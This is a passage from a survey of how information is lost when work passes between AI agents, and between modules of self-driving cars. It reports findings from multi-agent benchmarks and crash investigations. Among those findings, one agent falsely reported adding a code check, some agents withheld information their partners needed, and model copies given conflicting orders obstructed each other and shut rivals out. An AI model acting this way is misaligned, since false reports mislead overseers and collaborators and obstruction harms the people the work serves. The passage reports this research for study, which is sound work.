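| GPT-6 Astra | 1.31 | −0.49 | 0.72 | 1.08 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 2.59 | −0.05 | 0.82 | 1.82 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.03 | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.81 |

A new agent with the full record did about as well as the agent that had played the earlier lives, and slightly better with GPT-6 Astra. Writing each note from the full record recovered 82 per cent of the loss for GPT-6 Astra and 70 per cent for GPT-6.1 Sol, but only 40 per cent for the weaker GPT-5.6 Terra, which also lost the most in a single compression.

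These percentages come from the worst worlds, which probably include some where the chain did badly only by chance. Over all 56 worlds, the full record recovered 0.39 of the 0.64 marks that GPT-6.1 Sol lost, or 61 per cent. For GPT-6 Astra, on 29 worlds, it recovered 0.45 of 0.54 marks. Repeated compression still accounts for most of the loss in both cases.

### Why the full record helps

Some rules become apparent only when an agent compares several lives. Suppose a lamp blinks in one life and stays dim in the next, and a different dial setting works each time. An agent that can see both lives can infer that the lamp indicates the setting. An agent that has seen only one may leave the lamp out of its note because it doesn't realise the lamp matters, and its successor then has nothing to compare with its own observation. An agent writing its note from the full record can go back to a detail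 that seemed irrelevant at the time.

The notes fit this explanation. When GPT-6.1 Sol's note stated a rule correctly, the next note did too 89 per cent of the time, but a missing rule appeared in the next note only 14 per cent of the time. In Relay, the model's later notes on twelve mostly difficult worlds contained 24 per cent of the rules, compared with 47 per cent when the writer had the full record. The model lost almost nothing in worlds it could solve within two lives, where there was little to piece together.

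Better instructions to the writer did not help much. On its ten worst worlds, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 1.65 marks in Relay. It scored 1.98 when Liu asked it to revise the inherited note, and 1.57 when it had to keep a ledger of confirmed, rejected and open points. Longer notes helped more. With 1,500 characters, it scored 3.83, slightly more than the 3.47 it reached with 300-character notes written from the full record. Liu suggests that the extra space lets the writer pass on raw observations along with its conclusions.

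Ordinary compaction resembles Relay, because each new summary is based on the previous summary and the work done since. Liu recommends keeping the raw record outside the agent's context and giving it to the model that writes the next summary. The record of eight lives in these small worlds fits easily into a context window, but the record of a week's programming may not, and the model would then have to search it.

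Saving the record is also not enough by itself. One method Salle and colleagues tested wrote the full history to a file and told the agent where to find it. This did not improve scores, and GPT-5.3-Codex's result on PaperBench fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. Their agents saw the history only if they opened the file, whereas Liu showed the record directly to the writer. Their benchmarks also left most of the useful information in the agent's own files, so there was less to recover from the history.

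### Taking over another agent's code

In software work, the agent that takes over receives files as well as a note. In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) measured how much that agent has to rediscover when the files come with little explanation. They had a Qwen model work on 75 real repository problems and interrupted it at up to three points: after its first edit to the source code, after its first test result, and after its first edit following a failed test. This produced 181 half-finished repositories.

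Three successor models then took over each one under four conditions, which differed in what the successor received. With the repository only, it had the files and the original task. With the raw trace, it also had every command, output and edit so far. Free notes replaced the trace with a prose summary. Structured notes used fixed fields for details such as changed files, test evidence, remaining uncertainty and edits that might need reversing. A program filled in some of these fields from the logs, and the first model wrote the others.

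The table shows the share of problems solved and the median number of steps, counting the successor's actions and the tool outputs it received:

| Record | Qwen solved (%) | Qwen steps | Gemma solved (%) | Gemma steps | Devstral solved (%) | Devstral steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repository only | 46.4 | 99 | 42.5 | 49 | 34.3 | 175 |
| Raw trace | 52.5 | 41 | 49.2 | 21 | 49.2 | 73 |
| Free notes | 51.4 | 53 | 44.2 | 33 | 43.6 | 123 |
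| Structured notes | 50.8 | 55 | 43.6 | 39 | 44.8 | 125 |

Any account of the earlier work saved the three successors a great deal of effort but had a smaller effect on how often they succeeded. The raw trace raised the solved rate for all three, but the gains from notes were statistically significant only for Devstral. Fixed fields had no consistent advantage over free prose.

The raw trace made the opening prompt about nine times as long as notes did. Even so, successors that received the trace used far fewer tokens overall than those with only the repository, because they explored less. The trace was most useful after a failed test. The files show that the first agent changed something, but not which test failed or what the agent was trying to fix. In such cases, records of the earlier work raised Devstral's solved rate by up to 19.4 percentage points.

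Notes also pass on the first agent's interpretation, which may be wrong. Suppose it sees a test fail and writes that the failure has nothing to do with its edit. A successor with the raw output might notice that the test calls the edited function, but one with only the note has no reason to look unless it reruns the test. KC and Budathoki told every successor to treat the record as historical evidence and to check the repository before relying on the record. Even so, Gemma solved slightly fewer of the unfinished problems with notes than with the repository alone. KC and Budathoki warn that notes can do harm by omitting crucial evidence or by leading a successor to trust the earlier agent's reading too much.

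Such errors often persisted in Liu's chains. When one of GPT-6.1 Sol's notes contained a false rule, the next note repeated it in 60 per cent of cases and corrected it in 16 per cent. False rules made up only about 6 per cent of the facts in later notes, but each new player could test them during its own life.

In 61 of the 181 repositories, the first agent had already solved the problem when KC and Budathoki interrupted it. The successor then had to recognise this and leave the solution intact, which is difficult if the record doesn't show which tests have passed.

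## What it costs to divide information and decisions among agents

Successive summaries lose information when one agent takes over from another. Many systems create further handoffs by dividing work that a single agent could do. A developer may give several agents different facts about one problem, or have two agents edit the same program at once. Dividing the work helps only if the extra agents contribute more than the handoffs lose.

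### What a message can carry

Suppose a system has two web servers and two database servers, and one of them has failed, each with equal probability. A monitoring agent knows which one but tells a repair agent only its type. The repair agent will pick the right server only half the time, however capable it is. This is an instance of the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory which implies that a component that receives only a message cannot have more information about the source than the message carries.

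Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, apply the theorem to teams of language models. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything that a single agent would have in its context, and M the messages that the members of a team write on the basis of C. Then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M),

where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. In the server example, I(Y; C) is two bits and I(Y; M) is one.

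The lowest error rate achievable with C is never higher than the lowest achievable with M, because an agent that has C can always write the message M to itself and then do whatever the receiver would have done with it.

The theorem compares the best possible use of the context with the best possible use of the message, and real models fall short of both. A model may overlook a fact in a long record but use it correctly when it appears in a short message with little else. Tran and Kiela point out that once an agent in effect works from a degraded version of its context, the inequality no longer determines whether the agent or the team has more information. The theorem also doesn't account for the computation needed to reach a result. A message can contain a result that took an hour to work out, which the receiver could have derived from the same data but probably would not have. The theorem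 does not apply to a team whose members collect information that the single agent never had.

### One agent and a team with the same budget

Teams usually write more text than a single agent, so a team's higher score may only reflect more reasoning. Tran and Kiela therefore gave single agents and five team designs the same cap on thinking tokens, the text a model generates before its answer. They tested four models from the Qwen, DeepSeek and Gemini families on two sets of questions that require combining several facts.

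In the main team design, a planner splits the question into steps, workers complete the steps in turn, and an aggregator writes the answer. In the others, workers solve separate subtasks in parallel, take different roles, debate, or answer independently so that a judge can pick one answer. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers:

| Token cap | Single agent | Steps in turn | Parallel subtasks | Different roles | Debate | Independent answers |
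|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 32.2 | 36.3 | 37.0 | 28.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 37.9 | 36.9 | 38.1 | 38.8 | 33.3 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 38.7 | 39.9 | 42.3 | 42.0 | 42.0 |

The teams' lead at 100 tokens comes mostly from the Gemini models, which can exceed the cap. At that setting, the step-by-step team on Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote about three times as much visible reasoning as the single agent.

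At a cap of 10,000 tokens, three team designs had nearly caught up with the single agent, but they used far more of their allowance. On one question set, a single Qwen agent and the team with independent answers both scored 26.3 per cent, but the agent used 1,307 thinking tokens on average and the team used 5,571. Debate with Gemini 2.5 Pro broke the general pattern by beating the standard single agent at every cap on the harder question set, though it also wrote more reasoning each time.

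Every worker in the step-by-step team received the original question, so a handoff could lose only the earlier workers' reasoning. Sometimes the lost reasoning included the correct answer. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the single agent got 124 questions right that the team got wrong. In 23 of them, the correct answer appeared in the team's reasoning but not in its final answer. The single agent made the same mistake on 9 of the 72 questions that only the team got right.

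Tran and Kiela also tested their prediction that teams become competitive when a single agent cannot use its context well. They had a Qwen model write its reasoning, corrupted that text, and then had the model answer from the corrupted version. When they replaced 70 per cent of the text with random tokens, the step-by-step team scored 22.5 per cent and the single agent 20.0. When they masked 70 per cent of the words, the team scored 23.1 and the single agent 22.0. The single agent led when they replaced or masked only 30 per cent, and also when they deleted 70 per cent of the words or inserted irrelevant sentences.

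This is limited support for the prediction. The team's two wins were narrow, and the test corrupted the model's own reasoning but left the question intact. The test therefore does not establish that teams cope better with long or disorganised documents.

### Splitting facts that one agent could hold

Li, An and Du (2026), in *Sanzaru*, measured how much dividing information hurts performance by giving three agents puzzles that none of them can solve alone. The team has to cut the right wire on a simulated bomb. The agents are called Deaf, Mute and Blind, after the restrictions that the software imposes. Deaf can see the bomb and speak but receives no speech. Mute has the manual but can send only hand symbols, which have no agreed meaning at the start. Blind can cut the wires but can see neither the bomb nor the symbols. Deaf must therefore describe the bomb to Mute, read the answer from Mute's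 symbols, and tell Blind which wire to cut.

A team of three GPT-5.6-Luna agents solved 41 per cent of the puzzles, while a single agent with every view, the manual and the cutters solved 90 per cent. The gap was especially large where information went out of date. In the simpler puzzles with a light that changes colour every round, the single agent solved all of them and the team solved 27.8 per cent. The answer has to be right when Blind cuts the wire, which may be a round or more after Mute worked it out. In the simpler puzzles that require counting flashes, some of which drop out of the agents' history, both solved 44.4 per cent because the single agent lost track of the count too.

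Teams of Gemini-3.8-Flash agents solved 86 per cent of the puzzles under the same restrictions, so narrow channels alone do not explain the losses. Li and colleagues attribute about 60 per cent of 771 failures across seven models to communication. Some teams never agreed on what a symbol meant. In others, Deaf described the bomb to Blind, who could not use the description, instead of to Mute, who needed it. In 83 failures, the main problem was hesitation, in which an agent had a correct instruction for at least two turns but asked again instead of acting. Language models classified the failures, and a person reviewed only the cases where the models disagreed.

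Agents can normally write to one another freely, so the gap in *Sanzaru* is probably larger than in most real systems. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test without restrictions on communication. Four agents discuss a choice between two options, such as two job candidates, and then vote. The facts known to all four favour the wrong option, but the facts known to only one agent each should be enough to show that the other is better.

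A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. Groups running on Claude Mythos 5 were right in about 85 per cent of 400 episodes, and groups running on the other models in only 17 to 36 per cent. Random guessing would have scored 50 per cent, so the shared facts misled most groups. These scores do not distinguish between an agent that never mentions its private fact and a group that hears the fact but votes against it.

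Instructing agents to give more weight to a lone dissenter could make them too trusting. In another of Anthropic's tests, an agent chose routes using reports from four scripted scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The agent could identify the liar only by noticing contradictions between reports. At higher rates of lying, the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to about 62 per cent, while Mythos 5's stayed near 85 per cent. An agent that simply trusted its peers more would use more private facts in the first test but would also believe more lies in the second.

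Some agents do not share information even when they lose nothing by sharing it. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) tested models instructed to maximise the group's revenue. Several withheld information that their partners needed, yet performed almost perfectly when the experimenters automated the sharing, so they were evidently capable of the task. A small bonus for the sender made these models share more. An explicit procedure helped other models that could not work out how to proceed.

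Messages also only partly replace a shared view of the situation. In *CoCoBench* (2026), a benchmark of planning for teams of embodied agents, communication made up for only part of what the agents lost by not having a central view. Average success fell from 48.8 per cent with two agents to 43.1 per cent with four.

### Two agents changing the same program

When agents work at the same time, each one's decisions can also become outdated while the other is still working. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 652 programming tasks drawn from 12 open-source libraries. In each task, two agents must each add a different feature to the same program. The features are compatible but usually require changes to overlapping code. Each agent works on its own copy and cannot see the other's, but they can message each other at any time. At the end, a program merges the two sets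 of changes and runs the tests for both features. For comparison, one agent implements both features alone.

The table shows how many tasks each model completed:

| Model | One agent | Two agents |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 315 | 183 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 307 | 168 |
| MiniMax-M2 | 236 | 91 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 141 | 87 |
| Qwen3-30B | 41 | 30 |

Exchanging messages made no significant difference to success for any model, although agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on communication. But it significantly reduced merge conflicts for four of the five models. Agents could agree on who would edit which lines and still make incompatible choices about what the code should do. In one case, two agents carefully divided the lines between them but never discussed the parameter values their features depended on.

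Khatua and colleagues read the records of 50 failures and attributed 42 per cent to wrong expectations, meaning that one agent had clearly described its work but the other proceeded as if that work did not exist. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) quotes an example in which one agent warned that a conflict would follow if its partner added both a section header and the first agent's code. The partner replied that it would still add the complete section, including both.

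Broken commitments accounted for another 32 per cent. In one case, an agent promised to add a check at specified lines and later reported that it had done so, but the check was missing from the merged program. Its partner could not see the agent's copy and would have received the same report whether or not the check existed, so in Moses's terms it did not know that the check was there. The remaining 26 per cent were communication failures, such as an agent never answering its partner's direct question about which approach to take.

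Runs with early, specific plans tended to have better results. Conflicts occurred in 29.4 per cent of runs in which an agent sent a plan in its first turn, and in 51.5 per cent of the others. This is a correlation, but it held at seven of eight levels of difficulty. In successful runs, agents also named exact lines and confirmed with each other how the work was divided.

Human programmers can usually look at a colleague's unfinished changes, so the isolation in *CooperBench* probably accounts for part of the gap. The models tested are also old now. *Relic* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar loss on a subset of 47 *CooperBench* tasks. A single agent completed 26, and an ordinary pair completed fewer.

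Relic is a system in which agents propose working rules and software enforces the ones they adopt. For example, a change to a shared interface can trigger a review and a check for up-to-date test results. With Relic, the pair completed 28 of the 47 tasks, more than the ordinary pair. It also completed two more than the single agent, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

Du and colleagues also tested whether enforcement adds anything to written rules. New teams with no inherited rules scored 25.4 per cent on a measure of correct program behaviour. Teams given rules from earlier projects as text scored 34.6 per cent, and teams given the same rules with enforcement scored 41.2 per cent.

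Their work also casts some doubt on the absolute scores in *CooperBench*, because they excluded 183 of its 652 tasks as broken. If neither one agent nor two can complete a broken task, both success rates in the original study are too low, but the ratio between them is unaffected.

### Duplicate work and conflicting orders

Two agents can also fail because they independently make the same decision. *Decoupling Planning and Control for Instructable Agents* (Tang, Allen and colleagues, 2026) studies this in Overcooked, a video game in which players prepare and deliver soup together. Each player has a vision-language model as its planner, which writes instructions, and a smaller controller that carries them out. The planners can send each other messages, but the controllers do not process them.

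Tang and colleagues examined 100 failures by hand. In 96, the two planners had given their controllers nearly identical subtasks. Only 3 involved a controller that failed to follow its instruction. In *LADDER*, by contrast, physical execution was the main limit. Tang and colleagues' controllers were much more dependable, following 86 to 97 per cent of instructions in tests on three other games.

The figure of 96 does not prove that duplication caused every one of those failures. Tang and colleagues counted two instructions as near-duplicates if their textual similarity score exceeded 0.7. Cooking soup involves repeated steps, so two players may sometimes need to do similar things, and there is no corresponding count for successful games. Planning still helped overall. Teams with GPT-4o as planner scored 193.2, compared with 170.2 for the controllers alone.

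Putting one planner in charge of the messages can prevent duplication, but it can also create a bottleneck. Tang and colleagues tested Pico Park, a cooperative puzzle game, with two to eight players. Teams did better when any planner could message any other than when a central planner sent all the messages.

Copies of one model are especially likely to duplicate work, because they tend to respond to the same situation in the same way. When Anthropic started 30 agents at once to build a game together, 18 of them created a branch of the code with the same name. In a more open-ended exercise, agents could choose any impressive project and discuss it with one another. More than half chose one of two kinds of program, and those with similar projects ran into similar failures.

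A more serious conflict arises when agents have incompatible orders and do not know it. Anthropic told three copies of a model to convert the same program, each into a different programming language. None knew at first that the others existed. When their changes collided, the agents quickly assumed the interference was deliberate and began to obstruct each other in return. This happened with every model Anthropic tested.

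Each agent's context contained only its own instructions. The agents' orders would have conflicted even if every agent had known about all of them, but the agents would then have seen that a person had to choose between the orders. Some agents worked this out, agreed to stop and asked for human help. With Mythos 5, 98 per cent of 120 episodes ended in a truce, though sometimes only after one agent had shut the others out. Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or remained unsettled.

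### What a team can add

Teams of agents are more likely to succeed when their members can work without depending on one another's results. Anthropic had 45 agents search 15 open-source projects for security vulnerabilities. The agents shared a forum and reviewed each other's findings, and a separate agent decided which findings were new and valid. With Claude Mythos Preview, the group found 266 vulnerabilities. Independent agents running on the same model, each assigned to a particular part of the code, found 21.

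The swarm also had two large advantages. It used 27 million tokens, compared with 6.5 million for the independent agents, and it could search anywhere. About half of its findings were outside the core directories that Anthropic had directed the independent agents to. Within those directories, the two methods found roughly the same number of vulnerabilities per token.

Only 12 vulnerabilities appeared in both sets of results. The swarm found another 254, and the independent agents found another 9. The swarm's members built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of vulnerability, which may have helped. But the two groups differed in search area and budget as well as coordination, so the forum's contribution is unknown.

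Dividing roles can also help a model that does poorly alone. In *TeamBench* (2026), each role has its own tools and isolated workspace. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 20.0 percentage points higher as a team than alone. Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest model in both settings, rose only 2.2 points, from 35.6 to 37.8 per cent, and GPT-5.4 Mini fell 4.4 points. *TeamBench* suggests that separate roles supply planning that a struggling agent lacks, but add opportunities to fail for an agent that can already do most of the work.

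Newer models are also better at sharing code. Anthropic had swarms of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game, and tracked how many of their proposed changes were accepted into the shared version. In the largest swarms, Sonnet 4.6 agents proposed 876 changes and Opus 4.6 agents proposed 980, but few were accepted. Many conflicted with one another, and the agents abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents got most of their changes accepted, but mainly by working on separate files. Only Sonnet 5 agents got most of their changes accepted while working on the same files.

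Assigning roles in advance or appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference. Every model produced poor games. They ran at speeds unsuited to people and had interfaces that were hard to understand, so a high rate of accepted changes did not mean the agents had built something usable.

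## Self-driving cars: what crash investigations show about handoffs between modules

The developer of a self-driving car decides in advance what each component does, and the car records much of what the components pass to one another. Crash investigators can therefore compare what each component computed with what the next one received.

Developers call these components modules. In the usual design, perception software combines data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) to detect objects, label them and track their movement. A prediction module estimates where each object will go. A planner chooses a path and speed that avoid the predicted paths, and a control module turns this plan into steering, acceleration and braking. The planner may get only a list of labelled objects and their predicted paths, not the camera images. Some cars can send a question to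 a remote assistant, a person who gives information or advice but does not drive.

### The Uber crash in Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo test vehicle running Uber's experimental driving software struck and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk. A human operator sat behind the wheel to supervise. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated, and its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), contains a detailed timeline of the software's outputs.

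Uber's prediction module predicted an object's path from its goal, which depended on its label, and from the positions where the car had already detected it. The module assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. An object labelled "other" had no goal, and the module treated it as stationary. Whenever the perception module changed an object's label, the prediction module stopped using the object's earlier positions.

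| Seconds before impact | Label from perception | Predicted path | Planner's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | No avoidance |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | No avoidance |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | No avoidance |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | No avoidance |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane | No avoidance |
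| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | No avoidance |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | No avoidance |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path | Plans to steer around the object |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path | Detects an emergency but holds back braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |

The perception module never labelled the woman as a pedestrian, which was a plain error. But it tracked her until the crash, and her successive positions would have shown her moving across the road whatever her label. The prediction module lost this information each time the label changed. At those moments, its input was much the same as for an abandoned object, so in Moses's terms it could not determine that she was moving.

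Even a correct label might not have been enough. The software assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could predict that one would cross, but only if perception kept labelling the person as a pedestrian. The NTSB noted that Uber's cars had travelled this route about 50,000 times and that its operators occasionally encountered people crossing mid-block.

According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, by December 2018 Uber had changed the prediction module to keep an object's earlier positions when the object's label changed. Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through newer software and reported that this software would have recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and started braking more than 4 seconds before it. The newer software included many changes, so this result does not show how much keeping the earlier positions would have helped on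 its own.

### Why the Uber car did not brake in time

The planner detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but held back braking for the next second. Uber had designed it to do this whenever avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or a very abrupt change in braking. The delay gave the software time to rule out a false alarm and the operator time to take over. If the danger remained after that second, the software braked to its limit only when doing so would prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, so it never braked hard just to make an impact less severe.

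The design relied on the operator during that second, but the software did not alert her at the start of it. The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact. She had been looking down for most of the previous six seconds, towards where she had put her phone, and records show that her account was streaming a television programme. She took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react, even without a message from the software. It said the contributing factors included Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of operators. For example, supervisors rarely reviewed the in-car video.

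The Volvo's own emergency braking was off because the car maker and Uber considered it incompatible with Uber's software. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could misinterpret each other's signals. The brake module also had no rule for choosing between braking commands from two sources. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming that the sensors worked ideally, and found that its system would have avoided a collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

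Uber later moved its radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo on rules for which braking command takes priority. It also removed the one-second delay. It reported no increase in false alarms, though by then its cars were driving no faster than 25 mph.

### The Cruise crash in San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped, then moved again, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise (2024) published a partly redacted technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent, together with a law firm's report on how the company dealt with regulators.

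| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | What the software had computed or received | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| −4.8 | The predicted paths of the Nissan and the pedestrian could meet | The planner checked for conflicts only with its own path |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hit the pedestrian, but the software did not predict that either would enter the car's lane | The car continued at about 17.6 mph |
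| −0.25 | Perception had detected occupied space ahead but had no accurate track of the pedestrian | The car began to steer and brake |
| 0 | The collision detector wrongly inferred a side impact | The software selected a pull-over instead of an emergency stop |
| 1.78 | The car stopped in the outermost lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge | The software did not accept the location as a stopping place |
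| 1.83 | The pull-over was still incomplete | The car moved off, dragging the pedestrian |
| 5.8 | Wheel-speed data indicated a malfunction | The car began its final stop, which it completed at 8.8 seconds |

The collision detector worked out where the car had been hit from the object's tracked position just before impact. At that moment, the lidar sensors it relied on detected only the pedestrian's raised leg, which was bent out towards the next lane. The track was therefore wrong, and the detector placed her at the side of the car when she was in front of it.

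The software treated a side impact as less severe than a frontal one and was designed to respond by stopping in the outermost lane, away from active traffic. The planner followed this procedure correctly, but the collision had been misclassified as a side impact. The car was already in the outermost lane, so even under this procedure it could have stayed there if the map had been correct. According to Exponent, correcting either the collision type or the map would probably have kept the car stationary.

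Cruise's collision detector treated every object that was not a motor vehicle as a vulnerable person, so an unidentified object got the same response as a pedestrian. Unlike in Tempe, the unstable label therefore did not contribute to the wrong response after the impact. The handoff was still vulnerable to errors in the object's position.

Other parts of the car had evidence of what was happening. A side camera showed the pedestrian's legs throughout, and the perception system briefly detected them without labelling or tracking them. Her body also resisted the car's movement, which made a wheel spin. The software interpreted the wheel-speed data as a malfunction and stopped the car without recognising that someone was underneath.

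Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructed the events from the same documents. He argues that the car had enough information about a recent collision with a pedestrian that it should have waited for a remote assistant's approval before moving again. Instead, it moved off about a twentieth of a second after stopping. He notes that it might have continued for up to 100 feet if the wheel-speed problem had not stopped it.

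The initial impact is more disputed. Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably not have avoided it. Koopman points out that, by Exponent's own calculation, the car could have avoided the pedestrian by braking as soon as she landed in its lane, 0.78 seconds before impact, but it sent its first braking command about half a second after she landed. He also criticises the car for accelerating towards her earlier, while she was still crossing its lane. The prediction module had correctly estimated that she would be out of the way in time, so the handoff worked. Koopman objects to a planner that speeds up because of such a prediction, when California law requires drivers to slow down for people in a crosswalk.

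Cruise filed a recall with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, on 7 November 2023 over its software's behaviour after collisions. The recall notice likewise attributes the pull-over to the software wrongly classifying the collision as a side impact.

Cruise's handling of the crash was a separate, organisational failure. A contractor at the scene had photographed a trail of blood showing how far the car had moved, and remote assistants had seen the car pulling over, but Cruise did not interview the assistants until more than a week later. By the next morning, more than 100 employees knew about the dragging. Staff who briefed regulators that day played or tried to play a video but did not mention the dragging, and connection problems probably prevented some officials from seeing the whole event. The law firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, among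 other things.

### Remote assistance as a handoff

Asking a remote assistant for help involves two handoffs, the request and the answer, as does delegating to a subagent. In the Cruise crash, the car sent a three-second video of the impact to a centre in Arizona but did not wait for an answer, and it was already pulling over by the time assistants connected.

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a Waymo car that waited for remote help but got a wrong answer. On 12 January 2026, in Austin, Texas, a school bus had stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms extended. The empty Waymo car, coming from the opposite direction, was the first vehicle to stop. It sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant replied "No", and the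 car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. Nobody was hit.

The sequence suggests that a false report led the car to abandon a correct decision. The question may have made the error harder to detect because it asked both whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active, so a "no" could mean that either was false. With separate answers, the software could have compared each one with the car's sensor data. But the NTSB has published only preliminary findings and has not determined a probable cause. It has not explained why the assistant answered "No" or how the software weighed that answer against what the sensors detected.

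A person can also advise the car at a better moment. In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a student pedestrian in Santa Monica, California, and stopped in its lane almost immediately. According to the NTSB, a remote assistant called emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. The student had walked to the side of the road with minor injuries, so the case does not show what the car would have done if someone had been trapped underneath.

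### The school bus recall and its aftermath

The Austin incident was one of many. The trade magazine School Bus Fleet reports that the city's school district officials counted at least 19 cases of Waymo cars breaking school bus rules. It also reports that a Senate investigation raised concerns about how companies use remote assistants.

NHTSA opened an evaluation in October 2025, and Waymo filed a recall that December. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that were stopped or stopping for a school bus but moved on before its lights had gone off or its stop arm had retracted. The cars had already begun to respond to the bus, so a simple failure to notice it does not explain this. Perception may have lost track of the signals, or the planner may have stopped applying the rule even though it had correct information that the signals were still active.

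Waymo told NHTSA that it had updated all the affected cars by 17 November 2025, eight weeks before the Austin incident. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that, according to the agency's filing, most of the incidents NHTSA had identified in its earlier evaluation happened after the update. The query replaces that evaluation and will assess whether the update was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

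The Austin school district asked Waymo to stop operating during school bus hours, and Waymo refused. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman asks what criteria a company should use to decide whether to keep driving when it has proof that its cars are breaking road rules. This question applies regardless of which module was at fault.

Two other Waymo recalls from 2026 may have nothing to do with a handoff. NHTSA says that in one, a car could slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads, and in the other, a car could enter a closed motorway construction zone and continue at speed. In the first case, slowing down suggests that the car had detected something, but perception may have underestimated the water or the planner may have accepted too much risk. In the second, Waymo's planned remedy includes software to detect when a car is in a construction zone, which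 suggests that perception was at least part of the problem. Both remedies were still in development when the notices appeared. In the meantime, Waymo tightened its weather restrictions to address the first problem and limited motorway driving to address the second.

### Training perception and planning together

Developers can also train perception, prediction and planning together, an approach often called end-to-end. Training then uses errors in the car's driving to adjust the perception part as well as the planner. The parts can exchange large sets of numbers whose meaning nobody has specified, instead of a list of objects.

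This could help prevent the kind of information loss that occurred in Tempe. If an object's past movement helps the network drive well, training tends to make the network keep that information even when the object is hard to label. But training does not guarantee this, especially for rare events. Xie and colleagues trained a robot's planner and executor together, and the executor still ignored the planner's target positions.

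A jointly trained system can also be harder to investigate. The NTSB could reconstruct the Tempe crash in such detail because Uber's modules exchanged explicit labels and predicted paths. That interface also gave Uber a specific rule to change, the one that discarded an object's history when its label changed. Without such an interface, engineers would have to infer the fault from the car's behaviour or the network's internal activity, retrain the network, and test whether the fault had gone. Engineers can also state requirements for an explicit interface and test or formally verify them.

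A jointly trained network can still produce object lists, predicted paths or written reasons for people to inspect. Before treating such an output as the reason for a manoeuvre, an investigator would have to alter it and check whether the driving changes, as Karnik and colleagues did with the written reasoning of Alpamayo 1.5.

A system called "end-to-end" may still have interfaces between modules, and the term does not specify which ones. Exponent calls Cruise's prediction module end-to-end, but that module received tracked objects from perception and produced predicted paths for a separate planner. Joint training also leaves handoffs at the edges of the system. The network still has to send commands to the brakes, which may also receive commands from the car maker's emergency system, and it may depend on a remote assistant's answer.

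## Finding the component and the step that caused a failure

The investigators of the Tempe crash had a timed list of what each module computed, but a team of language-model agents leaves a record that is mostly prose. The agent that gives the wrong answer may also only be repeating another agent's mistake. Researchers first studied such failures by reading the records and sorting the failures they found into categories.

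### Failures sorted by people

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) introduced MAST, a widely cited classification of failures. Six experts read about 150 traces, or records of complete runs, which averaged over 15,000 lines each. They started without categories and continued until further traces revealed no new kinds of failure. Three annotators then independently labelled small batches of the same traces in three rounds, revising the definitions after each round. In the final rounds, their agreement reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

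OpenAI's o1 model then labelled all 1,642 traces from seven agent frameworks. Its agreement with the experts was lower, with a kappa of 0.77. It found 77 per cent of the failures they had marked, and 83 per cent of its labels were correct.

MAST has 14 failure modes in three categories. In the October 2025 version, problems of system design make up about 44 per cent of the recorded failures, misalignment between agents 32 per cent, and faulty verification 24 per cent. These are the modes most relevant to handoffs:

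| Mode | Category | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
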